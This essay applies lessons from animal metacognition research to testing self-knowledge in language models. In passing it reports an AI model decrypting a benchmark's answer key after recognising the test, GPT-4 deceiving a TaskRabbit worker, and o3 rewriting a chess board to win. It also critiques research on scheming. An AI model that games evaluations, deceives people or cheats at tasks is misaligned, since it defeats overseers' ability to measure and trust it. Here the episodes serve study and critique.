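# What research on animal metacognition teaches about testing self-knowledge in language models

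## What self-knowledge means, and how a test of it can mislead

Since the mid-1990s, some comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mental capacities across species, have asked whether animals can monitor their own minds. For instance, they ask whether a monkey turns down a memory test because it has detected that it no longer remembers. Researchers now ask a similar question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, they must infer an inner process from outward behaviour. That inference can be badly wrong, as psychologists learned from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

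### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse who lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to work out a sum or a date, or to spell a word, and Hans tapped out the answer with his right forefoot. He convinced many observers, including scientists. In *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he looked for another explanation.

Pfungst suspected that the answers came from the people standing by, so he gave each kind of problem both with a questioner who knew the answer and with one who did not. For the reading test, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into Hans's ear, so only Hans could have known the sum.

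| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Across all his series of tests, Pfungst found that the horse Clever Hans answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner didn't. He attributed the correct answers in the second case to chance.

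Pfungst then tested how the answer reached the horse. He fitted Hans with large blinders and stood to one side, where the horse could hear him but had trouble seeing him. Hans strained so hard to see him that Pfungst had to sort the 102 tests by whether the horse had succeeded. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he had seen the questioner, 6% of the 35 in which he certainly had not, and 18% of the 11 in which Pfungst could not tell. Hans wore the blinders in the successful tests too, so discomfort does not explain the failures. An earlier series with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted such tests as tests without sight, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual sign.

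The sign was a movement of the questioner's head. People leaned forward slightly after setting a problem, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a little, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. He asked for 13, stayed leaning forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

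The timing of the questioner's head movements made Hans look as if he doubted and corrected his own answers. If the upward jerk of the head came slightly late, Hans had already started to lift his hoof for another tap and drew it back with a kink in the movement. Pfungst wrote of the effect, "Hans appears not quite certain of his result." If the jerk came later still, the horse seemed to catch himself just before making a mistake. Spectators had taken such behavior as a sign of his mental powers.

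Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question spoken only inwardly, and his experiments seemed to support this. Hans failed 19 of 20 tests when the sound was supposedly blocked and answered all 28 questions correctly when it was not. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the sound blocked, and also when he had not asked the question even silently. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. An experiment can produce exactly the result a false theory predicts if the person running it causes that result.

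Researchers use Pfungst's method throughout the study of self-knowledge. He took a rival explanation, that Hans got the answer from the questioner, and looked for a condition in which it predicted a different result from real arithmetic. If Hans could add, he should do equally well whether or not anyone else knew the sum. Pfungst then tested him when nobody else knew it and counted the correct answers. Comparative psychologists also have a rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations, but Pfungst hardly needed it because he could choose between them from the counts.

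Konstantinos Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, see the same danger in research on artificial intelligence (AI). Image-recognition networks sometimes beat people at naming objects, yet their accuracy can collapse after changes to the image that no person would notice, because they rely on textures and other surface features. A test can also miss an ability that is there. Early experiments suggested that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object, but the dogs were following the container that had carried the reward, and other tasks later showed that they can track hidden objects.

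### Metacognition and the evidence for it

Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive states, such as knowing or remembering, and using the result to guide behaviour. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s. Joëlle Proust (2025) explains in *Metacognition* that researchers have used it both for knowledge about one's own thinking and for the mere ability to regulate it. The second sense is less demanding, since an animal with no concept of a mind might still regulate its thinking.

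*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gives the standard account of how monitoring and control fit together. It divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or perceiving, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates that model. In control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops a process at the object level. A system could have monitoring without control, but then its behaviour would not reveal the monitoring. This is one reason experimenters look for a decision that depends on monitoring.

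Nelson and Narens also treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained. They compared this to how a student of optics examines a telescope to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, instead of trusting what it shows as an early astronomer did. It makes sense to treat a language model's descriptions of its own doubts the same way.

Animals give no such reports, so all the evidence has to come from their behavior. Robert Hampton's 2009 paper *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* set four requirements for a laboratory demonstration. He illustrates them with a student who skips some questions in an exam.

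1. There must be a primary behaviour that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as answering the questions.
2. That accuracy must vary. A student who gets everything right gives the experimenter nothing to compare.
3. There must be a second observable behaviour that could reveal monitoring or control, such as skipping.
4. The experimenter must measure whether the two go together, that is, whether the student really did not know the answers to the questions she skipped.

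The fourth requirement is met most convincingly when the experimenter has manipulated the subject's knowledge, for example by never teaching it some of the answers, and so knows independently what the subject can and cannot know.

Monkeys, dolphins and rats have met all four, but Hampton's main point is that meeting them does not identify the mechanism. The student may skip a question because it belongs to a topic she always does badly in, which is a public cue that her classmates could use as well as she could. Or she may skip it because she searched her memory and found nothing, which is a private cue that only she has. Her skipping correlates with her accuracy in the same way in both cases. Hampton thought in 2009 that public cues might account for most or all of the animal results. Proust reports that a stronger consensus has since formed that many of the tests do show a procedural form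 of metacognition, which rests on past outcomes and needs no beliefs about one's own mind.

### What to know about a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a short run of digits. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The way text is split into tokens can distort a test. Voudouris and colleagues note that models appear weak at sums with large numbers partly because of how the digits are split into tokens, and that grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve the results.

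Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. The result is a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. In use, the model works from its context window, which holds the instructions, conversation and documents it can take in at once. An experimenter can place an invented history there, such as an earlier round of a game with its scores.

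Language models are pretrained on text that includes many passages in which people describe being unsure, trying to remember, and what it is like to be themselves. A model can therefore produce a convincing account of its inner states by adapting such passages to the conversation, a difficulty that animal researchers don't face. For this reason, Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, regards language models as exceptionally unsuited to giving trustworthy self-reports and tests them through their choices instead.

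A model does offer one measurement that animals lack, since experimenters can often read its token probabilities directly. For a multiple-choice question they take the probabilities of the letters A to D and summarise the spread as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. If the model puts everything on one letter, H is 0. If it gives each of the four letters 25%, H is 2 bits, the maximum. A split of 70, 10, 10 and 10% gives about 1.4 bits. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one answer, which may of course be wrong. Nor should anyone take entropy for something the model perceives. The network computes these probabilities at its last layer, and Ackerman points out that it has no direct access to them while it is choosing what to write. At most it has access to some earlier signal that correlates with them.

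Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 75% confidence to a large set of answers, about 75% of them should be right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A score of zero is perfect. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, separate calibration from sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model can have perfect calibration without any sensitivity, for example if it reports 75% confidence on every question and gets 75% of them right.

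Base models tend to be well calibrated because pretraining reduces prediction error. If a base model were overconfident across the board, scaling down its high probabilities would reduce that error, so training should remove the overconfidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument. Good calibration on single tokens is therefore weak evidence of self-monitoring, since it can arise without the model using information about its own state. Calibration over the meaning of whole answers may require more. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts it when the model has information, before its first token, about which answers it is likely to give.

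Post-training can worsen both calibration and sensitivity. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on a broad multiple-choice exam. Post-training raised accuracy but worsened calibration in all six. The expected calibration error averaged about 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the post-trained models in their usual chat format. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), further reinforcement learning made one model more confident in its responses but less sensitive, narrowing the gap in probability between correct and incorrect ones.

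Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to Pfungst's. They showed a model a question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation half the time and in the user's turn the other half. If the reported confidence depended only on what the model knew about the question, it should not have mattered who appeared to have given the answer. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence.

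### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Whether a model knows itself is really three questions, and each comes with its own rival explanations.

One kind of self-knowledge is a model's knowledge of what it knows. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model must either answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate, and the team tries to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass along the questions it would have got wrong. But a model that has only learned which topics and phrasings tend to go with hard questions should also pass along some of those questions.

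Another kind of self-knowledge is about which system the model is and what habits and abilities it has. Steyvers and Peters cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025), in which models could describe behaviours they had acquired in training even though the training data never described those behaviours. That is more interesting than a model giving its own name, which it may only have learned to say in post-training.

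The last is the model's context, especially whether it is being tested or in real use. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which that model, while being tested on finding obscure information on the web, recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A rival explanation for recognising a test is that test questions often have a distinctive style, which a model could pick up on while knowing little about its own situation.

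Success in one of these areas does not imply success in another, and none of them settles whether a system is conscious. Hampton allows that introspection may not require consciousness, although the two are closely linked in people, who also learn a great deal without being aware of it. Proust describes a dispute over whether metacognition in animals and infants involves conscious feelings. Ackerman distinguishes self-awareness from the capacity for subjective experience, but notes that some philosophers think subjective experience requires self-awareness. Even on their view, a model that passed every test of self-knowledge would have met one condition for consciousness and might not meet the others.

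## Morgan's canon and what counts as a simpler explanation

The rule of preferring the simpler explanation of an animal's behavior goes back to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, whose dog could let itself out of a gate by lifting the latch with its head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the dog first lifted the latch by accident and learned the trick from there. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have thought that the dog understood latches.

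### Morgan's argument

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Morgan wrote that nobody should explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a faculty lower on the psychological scale could explain it. Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon. He later added that the canon allows a higher explanation "if we already have independent evidence" that the animal has the higher process. So once experiments that rule out simpler explanations have established that a monkey can monitor its memory, a researcher may explain the monkey's next refusal of a memory test that way, even if habit would explain it too.

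People often take the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the general preference for simple theories. Morgan did not. He conceded that it may seem simpler to suppose that a clever animal reasons as people do, and replied that simple explanations are often false. A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river wearing away rock for ages. His own argument rested on evolution and ran roughly as follows:

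1. Evolution has shaped minds along with bodies, so mental faculties vary between species as anatomy does.
2. Higher faculties evolved out of lower ones, so an animal may have the lower without the higher.
3. People know only their own minds at first hand and have to interpret all others in terms of them, which makes it easy to see human faculties where there are none.
4. Therefore nobody should assume that an animal has a higher faculty without good reason.

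Few psychologists would now dispute the first step. The second is plausible for metacognition, since an animal needs a memory before it can monitor one. Morgan illustrated the third by imagining a chronometer that tries to work out what drives other clocks without opening them. It knows only its own mechanism, so it would explain a pendulum clock in terms of a mainspring and a balance wheel.

But if faculties vary so freely between species, an animal may have a higher faculty or lack it, and Morgan's argument gives no reason to assume either. Fitzpatrick points out in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan sometimes used the canon to defend the lower explanation and sometimes only to avoid accepting the higher one. Morgan's argument supports at most the second use.

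Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, find a stronger argument in Morgan's work, although defending it is not their main aim. It has two assumptions: an animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty is enough to produce some behaviour, the higher one would add nothing to that behaviour, so natural selection would not have favoured it. But this follows only if the higher faculty is useless for everything else too. A monkey might pass a memory test by habit and still have evolved the ability to monitor its memory because that helps it find food. A researcher could use the argument safely only after surveying everything the animal does.

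### What makes a process "lower"

Modern researchers usually call a process lower if it is less sophisticated. On that scale, reflexes come below learned associations, associations below reasoning, and reasoning about the world below reasoning about one's own mind. Metacognition is near the top, and sceptics have used the canon against it. Fitzpatrick quotes Crystal and Foote, who wrote in 2009 that the burden of proof falls on those who claim metacognition wherever associative learning or habit could account for the data. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had gone further in 2008 and inferred, at least provisionally, that animals have no metacognition. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because it treats merely thinking of a lower explanation as a reason to accept it.

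Sophistication is only one measure of simplicity, and other measures can favour the higher explanation. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal have both pointed out that when chimpanzees and humans behave alike, a higher process inherited from their common ancestor requires one evolutionary change, while separate processes in each species require two. An associative explanation may also need many assumptions about the animal's past experience. Some researchers doubt that the distinction between associative and cognitive explanations is real. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, argues that it is an artefact of how psychologists come up with hypotheses.

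A better defence of associative explanations is that associative learning is common, occurring in nearly all vertebrates and some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If researchers know that a species learns by association, they should rule out association as an explanation for its behaviour in a test before inferring something rarer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents this as a more limited use of the canon and cites the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who published "a qualified defence of associative learning" in 2012. Heyes thought that researchers too often forget to consider association, but she didn't think they should accept it by default. She wanted them to spell out both kinds of explanation in enough detail to predict different results.

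A little probability shows why:

odds after a result = odds before it × (probability of the result if the animal monitors itself ÷ probability of the result if it has learned an association)

Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 for self-monitoring over association. If both explanations predict a result equally well, the odds stay at 1 to 4, so the result is not evidence for association. If a further control then gives a result that is five times as likely under self-monitoring, the odds become 5 to 4 in its favour. How common a process is affects only the starting odds, which should differ between species. Fitzpatrick grants that metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's brain, but thinks it would be much less surprising in humans' closest relatives.

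### Which mistake is worse

Morgan thought it less harmful to underrate an animal than to underrate a person, since a low opinion of an animal's faculties hardly leads to injustice the way a low opinion of a neighbour may. This is the weakest part of his case, because people decide how to house and treat animals partly by what they think animals can feel and understand.

Underrating animals also holds back research. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees dance to communicate where food is. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted that explanation at the start.

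Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls Evidentialism, which holds that researchers should endorse an explanation only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, whether those are higher or lower. Sober made the same point in 2005 when he wrote that the only "prophylactic" psychologists need is empiricism. One might object that people are strongly inclined to see human minds in animals, as they did with Clever Hans, and that an even-handed rule doesn't correct for this. Fitzpatrick answers that psychologists have also been inclined the other way. For part of the twentieth century, many assumed without direct evidence that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. A rule that always favours the lower explanation would have made that mistake worse.

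Both mistakes also cause problems with language models. People who overrate a model's knowledge of what it knows will trust its confident errors. Researchers who underrate its ability to tell a test from real use may assume that it behaves as well elsewhere as it does in tests.

### The apes that seemed to talk

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) uses the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s to warn against overrating AI. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". This looked like an invented word, but she could have been naming the water and then the bird. Koko, a gorilla, learned over 1,000 signs from Francine Patterson, who called herself Koko's mother. The researchers recorded the most impressive episodes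 but did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He videotaped Nim's exchanges with the trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One "sentence" of 16 signs consisted entirely of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace asked whether the chimpanzees had simply learned that a lot of signing brought food or tickling sooner. His recordings and counts made this lower explanation persuasive, and funders withdrew from the field after he published.

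Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers do not want. They object that this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has vague theories and uses mental language that the results do not justify. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, deceived a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main claim about one OpenAI model, o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

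They also criticise a study in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Its researchers concluded that models can identify when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

AI safety researchers, including some whose experiments the paper criticises, have accepted much of this, especially the need for controls in any claim about how often a model does something. But they point out that a single case can show that a model is capable of an act, provided the act is too elaborate to be an accident. A single case can also refute the claim that a model never does it. They also defend describing models in mental terms. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage are little evidence of the actor's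 own desires. The researchers reply that most users interact with only one character, the default assistant, so it matters what that character believes and wants.

These replies are less convincing for self-knowledge than for cheating. A model's correct remark that it is unsure is simple enough to be a coincidence or a stock phrase, so a single transcript is weak evidence. If the "self" is a character, researchers also have to decide whether a report should be true of the character or of the network that produces it. For example, the assistant can say it is certain of an answer to which the network assigns a low probability.

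### Abilities that the tests missed

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a failure needs as much explaining as a success. They point to the dog experiments mentioned earlier, in which the experimenter moved the reward out of sight in a container, left it in a new place and then showed the dog the empty container, which drew the dog's attention away from the reward. An article in the magazine Asterisk gives another example. Gibbons did not pick up tools that researchers laid on the ground, and seemed unable to use them, but they used the tools readily when researchers hung them from a branch. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are better suited to swinging than to picking things up.

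Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe the same mistake in research on language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a model which fails a test must lack the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

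The way a researcher tests a model can also affect how well it does. A researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Models often do better when the probabilities are compared. A model might likewise do badly on a test of self-knowledge because it handles the confidence scale poorly.

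Anyone can blame any failure on the test, but that explanation is credible only if removing the supposed obstacle brings out the ability, as Lampinen's examples did.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the model achieved it in a non-human way. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it would not help with new ones. They consider the objection that the human way should be the standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human data. They agree that researchers have to begin from human abilities, but would not make the human mechanism part of the definition.

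Even that human standard may be unrealistic. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging animals against an exaggerated idea of how well people typically do, and he applied it to neural networks in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The remedy is to give people the same test and score them the same way. Someone who says a model lacks metacognition because its confidence is sometimes badly wrong should check how often people's confidence is badly wrong too.

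### What "lower" could mean for a language model

A language model did not evolve, so it has no position on Morgan's scale. People sometimes offer "it only predicts the next token" as the lower explanation, but that describes the model's task and leaves open what the network computes to do it, which could include self-monitoring. The Asterisk article mentions a network that researchers trained on transcripts of a board game. They found that the network had formed representations of the positions on the board to predict moves. Similarly, a network might use information about its own state to predict the words "I'm not sure".

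One could call a process lower if a network learns it earlier, but the order of learning doesn't show which process produced a particular answer when both are present. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned a form of addition. The networks both memorised answers and developed a general method, and for a while the memorised answers interfered with the general method.

Another way to apply Morgan's canon is to prefer the explanation that requires less machinery. Reproducing text may not require less than self-monitoring, depending on how much suitable text the model would need. If nobody has asked a question before, explaining the model's answer by stored passages could become very complicated, like an associative explanation that needs a long history of experience.

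When applying Morgan's canon to language models, it makes most sense to start with what researchers already know the models can do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this limited use of the canon. Pretraining guarantees that every language model can reproduce patterns in human writing, but nobody can be equally sure in advance that a given model monitors itself. Researchers should therefore take imitation seriously as an explanation from the start, as they do association in honeybees, but this should affect only how likely they consider each explanation before testing.

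### The imitation explanation

Morgan thought language gave students of human minds one great advantage over students of animal minds. He imagined two identical chronometers, each with an extra pair of hands that it could set at will to show the other how its wheels had stood at some earlier moment. He wrote that they could inform each other accurately only because their works were alike. Language models use our words for mental states, which correspond to the extra hands, but their internal workings are very different from ours. They also learned to use those words from how people use them.

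The imitation explanation is that a model adapts its apparent self-knowledge from its training text. Summerfield and colleagues, writing about scheming, note that models can copy strategies from human writing and generalise them to new situations. A model could similarly learn that people express doubt about obscure dates and long calculations, and do the same without any information about its own chances of being right. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. They raised it about sentience, because a system trained on people's descriptions of their feelings can produce the behaviour that would persuade people it has feelings, whether or not it does.

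This explanation has no close counterpart in animal research, because a monkey that declines a trial has never read about uncertainty. Any trick it has learned came from rewards and stimuli, which the experimenter usually controlled or can at least change. Hans's cues came from people standing near him, so Pfungst could block the horse's view. An experimenter can't block the influence of a model's training text in this way, because training has already changed the network, and that text may include descriptions of the tests themselves. Models can also pick up cues during a test. The Asterisk article warns that models are good at detecting what a user wants, so someone who expects a conscious machine may get answers that sound like one.

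Imitation can produce almost any sentence, so researchers can easily use it to explain away every result. Fitzpatrick describes how psychologists treated association this way, assuming that it could explain a wide range of complex behaviour and rarely examining whether it could. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued that traditional models of association cannot explain even the standard conditioning experiments. To avoid repeating this mistake, researchers need to say what imitation predicts and where it should fail.

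| What the researcher does | If the model imitates human text | If the model monitors its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Mixes questions that are hard for people with questions that are hard for the model | It expresses doubt where people would | It expresses doubt where it makes mistakes |
| Compares two models with similar training text and different strengths | They doubt the same answers | Each doubts the answers it gets wrong |
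| Changes what a model knows without adding any text about the change | Its doubts stay as they were | Its doubts change with its knowledge |

None of these comparisons is perfect. People have now written a lot online about the mistakes AI models make, so a model could learn from this writing to express doubt where models generally fail. Comparing two models helps address this problem, because general writing about AI would not explain why each model doubts its own mistakes but not the other's.

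Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, show how to test a simple explanation fairly against more complex ones. They studied knowledge of other minds, using a game in which the player is an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk. A computer program plays the employer and decides whether to inspect. The researchers wrote down three possible strategies as equations. A player might repeat choices that had been rewarded, without representing the employer at all, might track the employer's past choices, or might also anticipate how their own choices would influence the employer. The researchers then measured how well each set of equations predicted players' choices, and checked whether the best-predicting set could reproduce the players' behaviour.

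The strategy of anticipating one's own influence best fit how the 67 people played. The language models also showed signs of reasoning about the opponent, but the degree varied widely by developer and model size. Some models also played rock-paper-scissors. Models have biases in the usual version of that game, so the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, which made it harder for a model to rely on what people have written about the game.

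Even if a model learned to talk about itself by imitating human writing, it might still be monitoring itself. Children learn from other people to say "I don't know", and later say it because they have tried to remember something and failed. A model could likewise use learned words in response to its own state. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change that state while keeping the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

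## The uncertainty response, and how reward learning can imitate it

In 1995, the psychologist David Smith and colleagues published an experiment in which a bottlenosed dolphin could decline trials he found hard. This experiment began the study of uncertainty in animals, and Ackerman's Delegate Game for language models has the same basic structure. The dolphin experiment did not rule out a simpler explanation, that rewards and penalties had taught the dolphin which sounds to avoid. Psychologists have argued about that explanation ever since.

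### A dolphin near the limit of his hearing

*Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment and the objections to it. On each trial the dolphin heard a repeating tone and answered by swimming to a paddle. The correct response was High for a tone at 2,100 Hz and Low for a tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. Mistakes brought a timeout, during which he could earn no food. A third response, the uncertainty response, replaced the trial with an easier one.

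The researchers varied the pitch of the low tones to find where the dolphin could no longer tell them from 2,100 Hz. He had little trouble with much lower tones, but as they came closer to 2,100 Hz he answered High by mistake more and more often, until he was only guessing. He declined most often around the pitch where he was guessing, with a peak at 14 Hz below the high tone, which is about an eighth of the step between neighbouring piano keys.

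His swimming changed too. On easy trials he swam to the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard ones he slowed down and wavered, and he did this most at the pitches where he most often declined. The wavering could be a sign that he felt unsure, but it was also behavior that anyone at the poolside could see, and he may simply have learned to decline whenever he wavered.

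Smith and his co-authors saw other problems with their own experiment. The difficult tones were always the same few, and answering them usually led straight to a timeout, so the dolphin could have come to dislike and avoid them. Declining also brought an easy trial, which probably meant food, so the dolphin had another reason to choose the third response. Many later experimenters made this last problem worse by giving animals food directly for declining.

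In 1997, Shields, Smith and Washburn tried to remove the first problem by making sure that no particular stimulus was always difficult. They showed two rhesus monkeys pairs of rectangles filled with lit pixels. The monkeys could respond Same or Different, according to whether the densities matched, or decline the trial. The researchers mixed sparse pairs with dense ones, so a given rectangle could appear in an easy trial or a hard one. The monkeys still declined most often when the two densities were hard to tell apart. Six people did the same task, and their pattern of responses correlated with the monkeys' at 0.98.

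An associative theorist can answer that a small difference is also a stimulus, and that the monkeys learned to avoid small differences. Smith and colleagues object that if everything counts as a stimulus, the term no longer separates conditioning from a person's considered doubt about a philosophical proof. They are right that the term can be stretched too far, but in this task the difference was on the screen, where an experimenter could measure it, so the monkeys did not need information about their own minds to find the hard trials. The match with people doesn't show that the monkeys used such information either, since different processes can produce the same curve.

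### Chosen trials and forced trials

Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth introduced a further check in a 1999 study of pigeons. On some trials the animal can decline the test, and on others it has to take it. If the animal declines when it does not know the answer, it should be more accurate on the trials it chooses to take than on forced trials, because the forced trials include those it would have declined. This difference is called the chosen-forced advantage. Their pigeons showed some sign of it, but later experiments did not confirm it. Pigeons in those experiments declined more often as the test got harder, but were no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones.

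Rats did better in a 2007 experiment by Allison Foote and Crystal, which Crystal (2019) reviews in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. A rat heard a burst of noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds) by pressing one of two levers. Before the levers appeared, it poked its nose into one of two lit openings, one to take the test and the other to decline it. On forced trials, only the opening for taking the test was lit. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned three. The rats declined more often when the duration was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell as the test got harder, and it fell further on forced trials than on trials they chose to take.

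These data came from only three rats. According to Putanumonit's critical blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), the other five rats in the experiment never used the option to decline.

An animal could produce a chosen-forced advantage without monitoring itself. Suppose a test has four levels of difficulty, all equally common and recognisable from the stimulus. A correct answer earns 1 unit of food, an error earns 0 and declining earns 0.7. The animal has learned how much food it gets on average from answering at each level, and it declines when that average is below 0.7.

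| Level | Accuracy, and so average reward for taking the test | Reward for declining | What the animal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | Takes the test |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.7 | Takes the test |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.7 | Declines |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.7 | Declines |

On trials it chooses to take, the learner's accuracy is 0.90, the average of 0.95 and 0.85. On forced trials, it has to take all four levels, and its accuracy is 0.75, which is 15 percentage points lower. Declining raises its average reward from 0.75 to 0.80. But the learner knows only four averages, which the experimenter could have written down.

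An overall advantage on chosen trials therefore does not prove self-knowledge, and researchers have to compare chosen and forced trials within a single level. Suppose the animal now takes a fifth of the tests at levels 3 and 4. Overall it scores 0.85 on chosen trials, still above its 0.75 on forced trials. But at level 3 it scores 0.65 on both, because the tests it takes at that level are no easier for it than the ones it declines. A second animal knows the answer on 30% of level 3 trials, guesses on the rest and can tell which is which. It also scores 0.65 on forced trials at that level (0.30 plus half of 0.70), but if it takes only the tests it knows the answer to, it scores 1.0 on chosen trials.

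Foote and Crystal did compare chosen and forced trials at each level of difficulty, and on the hardest tests their rats did better when they had chosen to take them. The four averages cannot explain that. Any other explanation has to take into account that the same sound does not always seem the same length to a rat.

### Sensitivity, criterion and confidence

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for decisions based on noisy impressions. It assumes that the same stimulus produces a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions form a bell curve. The curves for two similar tones overlap. The listener sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers High when the impression falls above it.

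Two numbers describe the result. Call the proportion of high tones that get the answer High the hit rate, and the proportion of low tones that get the same answer the false-alarm rate. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is sensitivity, or how far apart the two curves are. The second, c, gives the position of the criterion. A listener with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If the same listener becomes readier to answer High, the rates might rise to 93% and 31%. That leaves d′ at about 2 but moves c to about −0.5. Without this separation, a mere change in willingness to answer High could pass for better or worse hearing.

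The usual model of an animal that can also decline has two criteria. The animal gives one answer below the lower criterion and the other answer above the upper one, and declines in between. Moving the criteria apart makes it decline more often without changing how well it hears.

The same approach can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Simply comparing how often a subject is confident when right and when wrong can mislead, because the difference tends to grow when the primary task gets easier, even if the subject is no better at judging itself. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if confidence made full use of the evidence behind the answers. If a subject has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 2, its confidence uses all of that evidence. If its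 meta-d′ is 1, its confidence uses much less of it, and if its meta-d′ is 0, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

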